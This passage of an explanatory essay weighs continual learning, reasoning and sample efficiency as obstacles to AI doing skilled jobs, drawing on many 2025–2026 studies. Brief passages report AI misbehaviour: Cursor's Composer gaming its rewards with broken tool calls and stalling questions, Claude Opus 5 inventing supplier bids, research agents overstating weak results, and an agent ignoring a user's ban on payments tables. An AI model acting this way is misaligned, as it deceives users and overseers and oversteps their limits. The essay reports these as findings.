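| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation from answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation from answers the student wrote | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

Self-distillation helped, but it did worse than training on varied examples. For twenty short facts, storing them in a text file clearly works better than any of these methods. With the fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly, although that figure comes from more lenient marking.

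How much a model forgets may depend mostly on how it learns later facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the method for each part. The model answered only 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts came as repeated statements, but 44–48% when they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. So teaching a fact with varied examples doesn't protect it from later training on repeated statements. This is a problem for a system that has to learn from whatever its users type.

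The earlier facts hadn't vanished, either. O'Neill and colleagues found that when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the statement of that fact. This suggests that some forgetting is a failure to access what was learned, which may be easier to fix than erasure. O'Neill and colleagues tried forcing successive updates to use different directions in the network, but this made little difference.

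### No method for every kind of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, including some that only rewrite the prompt. When Qwen3-8B learned tool use, finance and biology in turn, self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above the starting score on all three. GEPA, which repeatedly improves the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, which shows that forgetting can also happen when only the prompt changes.

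The ranking changed when the task was to update facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the new facts best but got worse at the unchanged ones. Self-distillation did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. Reinforcement learning was the best way to change the weights, gaining 1.6 points on average without harming the unchanged facts. But reinforcement learning made performance worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback is mostly noise.

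These comparisons don't rank the methods fairly, because they use one fairly small model and a modified version of self-distillation. In that version, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, which wasn't given the new fact, so its outputs unsurprisingly reflect outdated facts. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a single update rule will soon handle everything a job involves. The bookkeeper has to learn skills, replace old facts and notice weak patterns, often in the same week.

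Training can work better when the material is well prepared. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a Georgia Tech method in which another language model turns news into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for training. On questions about invented events, Gemma 3 scored 79% with Synapse and 54% with one of the best alternatives. But ordinary search was better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and the team hasn't tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

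Two experiments from the same month skipped training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one in which researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, some graded maths answers and a Python workspace. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session began from the original weights, so edits did not carry over from one session to the next. Nobody seems to have replicated the result yet.

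In the other experiment, by a group at MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Astra did this by fixing a known bug, so much of the gain may have come from unblocking an ability the small model already had. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. A system that could edit its own weights as easily as its notes would learn remarkably well, but these experiments are far from producing one.

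### A new version every five hours

The largest test of learning from use is Composer, the AI agent in a commercial programming tool made by Cursor. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns them into rewards, for instance by checking whether the user kept the agent's edit or sent an annoyed reply. It then uses these rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor tests each new version for lost abilities before releasing it, and can release one every five hours.

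The gains were small. According to daily.dev, users kept Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to cheat, sometimes making broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Both behaviors illustrate Douglas's earlier warning that records of use are poor training data.

Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion weights in total. If Cursor uses the same method on those versions, the method works on models more than thirty times as large as the 27-billion-weight model in the experiment.

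Cursor's system counts as continual learning, but every user gets the same weights. It is the periodic retraining that Amodei relies on, done in hours instead of months. A version of Composer for accountants wouldn't learn that one bakery client wants two pages, because that client's sessions would be a tiny fraction of the billions of tokens it trains on.

### One set of weights or many

A product could learn each client's preferences if each client had separate weights, but this would be inefficient in the same way as Patel's weight forks. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, and a chip has to read essentially all of it to produce a token. If a hundred clients share the weights, the chip can read them once to produce a token for each client, but it has to read 1.6 TB if every client has a separate copy.

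LoRA avoids most of this cost. For a block of weights *W* and an input *x*, it computes

*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*),

where *A* and *B* are the small matrices that belong to one user. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, whereas *A* and *B* together can have as few as 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The chip can compute *Wx* for all users together and do only the small part separately. But then each user's experience has to fit in those few extra weights. Hope has the opposite problem, because almost all of its weights can change in every session.

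*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that companies will adopt such models before consumers do. A firm that pays an engineer more than $200,000 a year could afford its own constantly updated model if it had learned the firm's code and habits as well as the engineer has.

Shared weights are cheaper but bring back the privacy problem, since a competitor might be able to extract the bakery's figures from them. Deleting the figures later would be hard, because O'Neill and colleagues found traces of facts that their models seemed to have forgotten. However, they detected those traces by checking a statement they already knew, which is much easier than extracting a secret. Bad actors could also easily train a model to be racist if every user's reaction changed the weights, as Transformer points out.

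### A model that needs testing again

Companies also like fixed weights because they can test them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning during use is "loss of certification", not the computing it requires. A released model builds up benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside auditor's approval. These apply to one particular set of weights and lapse when the weights change. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn while its released file stays the same. That would help with version control, but the auditor approved the model's behaviour, which still changes when the model learns.

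A model that keeps learning is also harder to make safe. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single fixed model. Goodhart says that customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today, and that a model that learns could behave differently for different users.

Cursor shows that a company can test a changing model automatically if it has good tests and one shared set of weights. A company with ten thousand private versions would need ten thousand test runs per update, and only the client could judge some of the changes. A bad note also changes what an agent does, but it is easier to correct than a bad weight change.

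### Did anyone solve it in 2026?

Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. As of early December, no frontier laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model that updates its weights from each user's experience and keeps the changes. Zvi's newsletter *AI #197*, from 4 December, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have claimed that it learns this way. A laboratory could have such a system privately, or use one without advertising it.

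The closest claims to this kind of learning come from Elon Musk's companies. In February, Musk promised that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from real-world use, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026). Ordinary weekly retraining would fit that description, and xAI doesn't seem to have explained what it did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by July the company, now called SpaceXAI, had acquired Cursor. So one frontier developer owns a product that has learned from use by changing its weights, though Cursor built the system before the acquisition and every user gets the same updates.

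Whether Douglas was wrong depends partly on what he meant, because he left open whether text notes would be enough. Models got better at learning through notes during the year, as the later results from Epoch AI's board game suggest, and he could fairly call that progress. But the problem still seems unsolved, because agents lose track of changed facts and misapply their own lessons, and the methods for changing weights cause models to forget too much or learn too little about any one user.

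## Is reasoning a larger obstacle than memory?

A model that kept everything it learned could still be a poor bookkeeper if it reasoned badly about what it remembered.

"Reasoning" covers several abilities, though, and models have improved at them unevenly. The bookkeeper reasons when she works out a tax bill from a complete set of figures, when she gets through a year's accounts without a mistake in hundreds of entries, and when she decides which odd figures to ask about. Current models are extremely good at problems like the tax bill, where the question is clear and someone can check the answer. They are less reliable over hundreds of steps, and they seem weakest at deciding what deserves attention.

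### Problems with a definite answer

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems. Tier 4 contains the hardest ones.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Original 50 | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 48 of the original set | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 48 of the original set | 38% |
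| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 43, after corrections | About 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 43, after corrections | 98% |

The GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, respectively. OpenAI itself announced Astra's score, which corresponds to 42 of the 43 problems. QbitAI reported in September that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

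Some of this rise comes from better marking. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems across all the tiers and removed twelve, according to the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026). Scores went up for every model while the rankings barely changed, which suggests that right answers had been marked wrong in the old version. We can't tell how much of the jump from 38% to 88% came from the corrections. But GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 38% on the uncorrected problems, less than a year after the best model scored 5%.

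OpenAI's models could also have seen the answers, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions. Epoch checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 that Epoch hasn't shared. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a model that had memorised the answers should have done better on the problems that OpenAI has.

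Progress on unfamiliar puzzles has been just as fast. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

After these results, it is very hard to maintain the older claim that language models can't reason and only recombine text they have seen. The results don't rule out a narrower claim, that models reason well only when the goal is defined and success is easy to check. In all of these tests, the model is given a problem to solve or a game it can win, and a computer can check the result. Work on a client's accounts doesn't come with a ready-made way to check the answer.

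### Staying right for hundreds of steps

A model can get almost all short tasks right and still fail most long ones. Suppose an agent closes a year's accounts in 200 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. If a single mistake spoils the accounts, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

The agent could also reach 82% while making mistakes in 1% of its steps if it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of them, because 99.9% of its steps would then end up correct. So an agent's reliability over a long task depends on how well it checks its work as well as on how often it makes mistakes.

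*The Agent Board* (2026) describes METR's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability. METR usually quotes the horizon for 50% success. GPT-5's was 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, though a March correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Later figures were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't seem to have published a horizon for Astra.

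A client wouldn't accept accounts that are right half the time. To see what greater reliability costs, assume that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the 50% horizon. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*T*. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

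The true gap is probably wider, because some short tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length, and the model fails those almost every time. But the 80% horizon is also growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it was doubling about every four months.

The formula also doesn't account for when a mistake happens. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examined agents in fully predictable environments, where bad luck couldn't cause failure. Agents that judged one step at a time failed because they planned badly. They tended to make a short-sighted choice early and rarely recovered from it. Agents that compared whole sequences of actions before choosing stayed on course much longer and could recover from errors made at any point.

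Confident false statements, like GPT-5's invented answers on SimpleQA, also compound, because later steps build on them. Newer models also state falsehoods on purpose. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and made record profits while running a simulated vending-machine business. A better memory would help with some honest mistakes, such as misremembering an invoice, but it would not stop a model from inventing bids.

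### Judging what is worth doing

Much of the most valuable work starts with a question that nobody has made precise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from an unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to review its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

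They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had proposed directions much like those the human researchers had chosen. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished early, with more than half of the money unspent, although their papers didn't meet the agents' own standard for success.

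Very little of this looks like forgetting. The agents could see how much they had spent at any time. They also sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors found later, but the agents added caveats and carried on. The agents also drifted from explicit instructions about the paper's length and how long to explore, which could be a memory problem.

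Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and harness probably didn't cause them.

AI-written papers have passed peer review elsewhere. One of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop, and a company reported that a major language conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. But acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only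 the successes. The two rejections are better evidence about these agents because the reviewers knew the subject well.

OpenAI's own figures also show that its agents needed human help. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. That figure doesn't show whether people were supplying judgement, for example by saying that an experiment was pointless, or memory, for example by mentioning that a colleague had tried it last year.

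That ambiguity matters because judgement may itself come from experience, which is the best argument for treating memory as the deeper problem. Human researchers learn what makes a result publishable partly by having papers rejected. An agent that kept the lessons of fifty rejections might learn this too, in which case the poor judgement in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment would result from a lack of continual learning.

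But the agents received dozens of critical reviews within a single project and made poor use of them. Similarly, the models in Epoch's board game improved only a little when given an expert's guide. An agent that can't act well on advice in front of it won't gain much from remembering more advice. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* proposes a series of research projects that would help to show whether judgement improves with practice.

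### Do long tasks fail because the agent forgets?

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was among the first studies to address this question directly. Its agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each task was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. At each step, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes.

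Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average and beat the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Usually, the agent knew an order's expected delivery date from an email and assumed on that morning that the goods had already arrived. Restocking failed because they were due later in the day. A person would have waited or checked again. Sonnet instead declared the business closed, found that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

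Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its context window filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits didn't seem to cause the breakdowns.

The correlation doesn't establish this. It compares nine averages, so it is weak evidence about individual runs. More importantly, an agent begins to lose its early history only when its context window fills, so an agent that failed through forgetting would fail some time afterwards. Seven of the nine models did stop selling after their windows had filled, Sonnet by 51 days. Because their input had stopped growing by then, Backlund and Petersson's data are good evidence against a different explanation, that models failed because their input kept growing.

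They have better evidence in the runs themselves. The agents that misjudged a delivery had the relevant email but read too much into it. When Backlund and Petersson varied GPT-4o mini's context window from 10,000 to 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. All of these models are now very old, but the right question to ask about newer ones is still whether their failures come from reasoning or memory.

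In the successor, Vending-Bench 2, the business runs for a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for a typical programming benchmark, according to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and the best models earn a small fraction of that. Opus 5's record average of $11,182 comes from a version in which agents compete with each other, so it isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate.

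*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a harder task, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent has to use sales, complaints and cancellations to infer what customers want, while competitors and the economy change. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than $1 million, and none of them beat a program that follows fixed rules.

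The agents could search a database of the company's history at any time, so they hadn't lost the record of what happened. Chen and colleagues found that agents performed better when they were better at inferring hidden causes, predicting delayed effects and responding to competitors. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive once it had built up some cash, and at one point it lost all its customers. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them, and it kept adjusting its strategy. An agent could still forget why it had adopted a strategy, since a sales database wouldn't record that. But the success of the fixed program suggests that sensible decisions mattered more than a year of accumulated lessons, unless the program's rules depended on its designers' knowledge of the simulation.

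### Sorting failures by cause

A more systematic approach is to label what went wrong in failed runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this for more than 3,100 runs by agents that used websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer by adding steps or combining several tasks into one. Success held up for a while and then dropped sharply, rather than falling gradually as it would if small errors simply compounded.

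An AI judge assigned the failures to seven categories. Bad plans, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and accumulated errors made up 72.5%. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, information that had dropped out of the context, and what Wang and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context window. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later it proposes deleting part of their index.

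So memory in the ordinary sense accounts for well under 27.5% of these failures. That is probably the clearest figure available, but it is imprecise. The categories overlap, because an agent may plan badly after forgetting something. Wang and colleagues checked the judge against a person on only 40 runs, and the models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are no longer current. The researchers also report that forgetting, like bad planning, became more prominent as tasks got longer, and their tasks were still far shorter than the food wholesaler's half-year.

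### Information that the model has but doesn't use

A bigger memory wouldn't stop a model from ignoring a constraint. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reproduced this failure in single prompts. Models had to follow a formatting rule, such as ending with a certain phrase, while they answered a question or summarised an article. The extra task reduced compliance by 2–21%. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end the answer and hardly at all for rules about what to avoid. Models might therefore follow the bakery's "no charts" rule more reliably than an instruction to finish with the cash balance.

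Psychologists use the term executive functions for a group of abilities that includes ignoring distractions, switching to a new rule, and working memory, which is the ability to hold and use information during a task. People with good working memory tend to be good at the other two as well. The same doesn't seem to be true of language models, which de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave standard tests of all three abilities in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*.

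The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven. They did much worse at sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right, but the models got 12–41% when given the same instructions as people. Guessing among the three possible rules would give about 33%. Brenda Milner, who tested H.M., used the same task in 1963 to study damage to the frontal lobes. On these two tests, the models have almost the opposite profile to H.M., because they have too little control over what they remember.

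In another test, the models had to respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours called for a different response, most models got only 40–60% right. Letting a model write out its reasoning first raised one score from 47% to 91% and another from 64% to 98.5%, but it used hundreds of tokens for a task that takes a person half a second. Writing out the reasoning helped much less with card sorting. Neuroscience News describes a similar weakness in a test where models had to name the colour of the ink and ignore the word. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words.

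De Langis and colleagues argue from this evidence that the bottleneck in models' intelligence is executive control, not working memory. They tested fairly small open models, mostly from 2024, and a system that can work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games would probably find card sorting easy. Their tests also don't measure long-term memory, because each one fits in a single session. But the results do show that a model can store information without using it well, and newer models still seem to have some of the same trouble, judging by the agents that ignored their own reviewers.

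Nearly all of these studies are biased towards blaming reasoning, because their tasks, like METR's, don't require a year's experience. For work that comes with a complete brief, poor planning and judgement do seem to be larger limits than lost memory. To test work like the bookkeeper's, researchers could give the same model a client it had served for a year and a new one. An experienced bookkeeper could then sort the mistakes on each into those caused by missing information and those caused by mishandling information the model had.

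## Is learning from scarce data a larger obstacle?

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data or practice to reach a given level of skill. An agent can reason well about each case and still need far too many cases to learn what they have in common. Sample efficiency is also separate from memory, since an agent may store everything and still learn slowly from it, or learn quickly and then forget.

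### Ten negotiations, two learners

Suppose the food wholesaler has two sales agents with perfect records of the same ten negotiations. Each record shows whether the buyer signed and contains the answers to thirteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the month was ending and whether the wholesaler offered free delivery. In fact, buyers sign when both of those are true and not otherwise.

The first agent expects one or two details to determine the outcome. With thirteen details, there are 808 possible rules of that kind. In the best case, each negotiation rules out half of the remaining rules, so ten negotiations can identify one rule among up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

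The second agent assumes nothing about which details matter, so it treats every combination of answers as a different kind of negotiation. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and ten records cover at most ten of them. If the answers varied at random, the agent would encounter about 70% of the combinations in ten thousand negotiations, which would take 83 years at ten a month.

The second agent lacks the first agent's expectation that only a few details matter. Better memory can't help it, because it hasn't forgotten anything. Researchers call such expectations priors, and much of the debate about people and models is about where people's priors come from.

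### Sutskever's two students

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. He was trying to explain why models did well on hard tests but had much less economic effect than people would expect from their scores. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

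Sutskever offered two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. Or developers may choose practice tasks with the public tests in mind, so that models become better at those tests than at real work. The second explanation also requires models to generalise badly, because otherwise the practice would help elsewhere too.

Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Models are an extreme version of the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. The comparison describes well how models acquired their skills, but it doesn't explain why the two students differ, beyond Sutskever's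 remark that the second has "it".

Evolution is the obvious candidate to explain why people can learn from so little data. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, and thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors didn't do algebra or write programs, so he concludes that people who learn these things quickly must have a better way of learning. His argument is strong against inherited knowledge of particular subjects, but weaker against inherited expectations as general as the first sales agent's, which would help with algebra as much as with hunting.

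Sutskever thinks part of the answer is a value function, a running sense of how well things are going, like the one Sutton described in a chess player. It lets a teenager notice that she is driving badly without waiting for an instructor. But he thinks a value function only makes learning faster, so something else is missing. He has ideas about what, but won't discuss them in public. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, so he has a commercial reason for making the claim and for keeping his ideas private.

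### Work that nobody can replay

In June 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that training works well where a computer can check the result and the model can repeat the task many times from the same starting point.

A common training method, GRPO, shows why repetition matters. The model attempts one task many times, and attempt *j* with score *R*ⱼ gets the training signal

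*A*ⱼ = (*R*ⱼ − mean of all scores) / (standard deviation of all scores).

If four of sixteen attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. With only one attempt, the score equals the mean, so there is no training signal.

Programming suits this method well because a developer can put a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a program with a missing feature. Computer use is often just as easy to check, for example by seeing whether an agent ordered a parcel. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of sites such as Gmail or Slack instead, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why AI has improved more slowly at computer use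 than at programming, along with a shortage of good visual training data. He expects AI to get good at building the imitations, and computer use to improve a lot as a result.

He sees no such solution for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Patel asks what practice environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. A lawyer can't rerun a trial with a different opening speech to see whether the verdict changes. The wholesaler can't rerun a negotiation either, because hearing the first offer changes how the buyer responds to the second.

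There are ways around this, though. Some methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt should go, so that a single attempt can be compared with the prediction, but that network needs many cases too. An agent can also learn a model of its surroundings and practise inside it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post that defends current methods, describes how Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game. Another system, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours' play on each. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people.

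An election gives sparse feedback, much like the Atari game Private Eye. Sutton and Javed also doubt simulated experience because of their big world hypothesis, and Sequoia Capital reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Still, lawyers learn a great deal from other people's cases, and a model has been trained on far more of those than any lawyer has read. Patel's argument therefore applies best to what hasn't been written down.

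### How large is the gap?

Estimates of the gap differ enormously because they count different things. Patel's earlier essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, counts words, while the forum post also counts signals from the eyes.

| What is counted | Person | AI | AI's data compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, in Patel's essay | About 200 million by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | About 50,000 to a million times as much |
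| Words and sensory data, in Patel's essay | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Roughly a thousand times as much |
| Driving, in Patel's essay | 20 hours of practice plus 16 years of life | Waymo's and Tesla's driving data | At least 1,000–10,000 times as much |
| Practice at StarCraft II, in the forum post | Well under a year | 18 years of human games plus 13,300 years of self-play | More than 13,000 times as much |
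| Information from the eyes against text, in the forum post | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | A fifteenth as much |

The last row reverses the result because it counts what a person sees. The post assumes that each eye has a million nerve fibres carrying 10 bits a second, and adds only 20% for the second eye because the two see nearly the same thing. Over 200 million waking seconds, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, about a fifteenth as much.

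But most of those bits probably aren't what makes people capable. Patel points out that blind people and deaf people are as generally intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same objection in the comments on the post and adds that a fair count would include the images used to train models. Counting only words is also unfair, since a child who hears "hot" may have just touched the stove.

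Some people would count billions of years of evolution as part of the data humans learn from. Patel replies that the genome is only about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold the equivalent of a frontier model's terabytes of weights. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to good settings for learning. He is probably right, but we can infer little from the genome's size about how much data those settings save. For example, the first sales agent's advantage fits in one sentence, but it cut the number of negotiations needed from ten thousand to ten.

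A 2018 experiment described in the forum post shows how much people rely on what they already expect. Researchers disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognize a ladder or a monster. Players then took over twenty minutes to finish, up from under two. Removing such cues hardly affected a learning program, because it had never used them.

The fairest comparison seems to be between an educated adult and a pretrained model when both are learning something new. Patel notes that an adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. But according to the forum post, the same model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context window. So models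 learn slowly when training changes their weights but can sometimes learn very quickly in context.

Making models bigger wouldn't remove the first problem. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, gives a model's loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When a developer divides computing power between size and data as efficiently as possible, the size term is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. That would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny beside a gap of thousands.

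However, the formula describes only one way of training. Developers can also repeat data, generate variations on it, or have models practise inside learned models of the world, usually by using more computing power on each real example. The post suggests that combining such methods could close most of the gap. Byrnes disagrees, saying that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, books and videos. The post accepts that some ideas are missing but suggests that they probably won't look very exotic.

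### Paying for the training once

Even a very large gap might not matter much, because a developer pays for training once and then uses the model in billions of sessions. Patel presents this reply fairly, noting that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer would be a terrible hire, but a model can do that reading once for everybody. According to the forum post, AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it always needed a hundred times as much data as people. On this view, only learning within a session has to be efficient.

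This reply is convincing for common tasks but, as with the biologist's slides, not for work that is specific to one workplace or that changes faster than developers can retrain their models. Patel would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in mid-2026, because he thinks their work still contains enough unfamiliar problems.

### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

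AI companies have a more ambitious answer. If they train models on millions of checkable tasks, the models may develop a general problem-solving ability that also works in a courtroom. Patel calls this an open question. Experiments so far have tested transfer between tasks that are much more alike.

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on maths problems, and a program checked its answers. They trained another on open-ended conversation, and a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, scored its replies.

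| Training | Maths score (MATH500) | Conversation score (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths with a checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Maths practice helped with conversation, but the model scored only half as well as one that practised conversation directly. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from a range of subjects, still fell short at 30.3%. Conversation practice helped with maths almost as much as maths practice did. These gains may overstate transfer between skills, because the untrained model could barely hold a conversation and any practice might have taught it the basics.

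Training on one kind of task can also make a model better or worse at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. In one model, training reduced the average number of different strategies used on a question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in sixteen attempts before training.

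Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that training changes which strategies a model tends to use. The model then does better on a new task if those strategies work there, and worse if it uses them in place of the right one. For example, a habit of looking for one exact answer would help in calculating a tax bill but could hurt in a negotiation.

Agents show a similar pattern. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in three others. In early experiments, agents got worse in the unfamiliar environments as they got better in the training environment. Surface resemblance between environments predicted transfer poorly. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a simulated household did, although the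 household looks much more like a laboratory. Training transferred better from environments that required harder planning and gave the agent more information to sort through.

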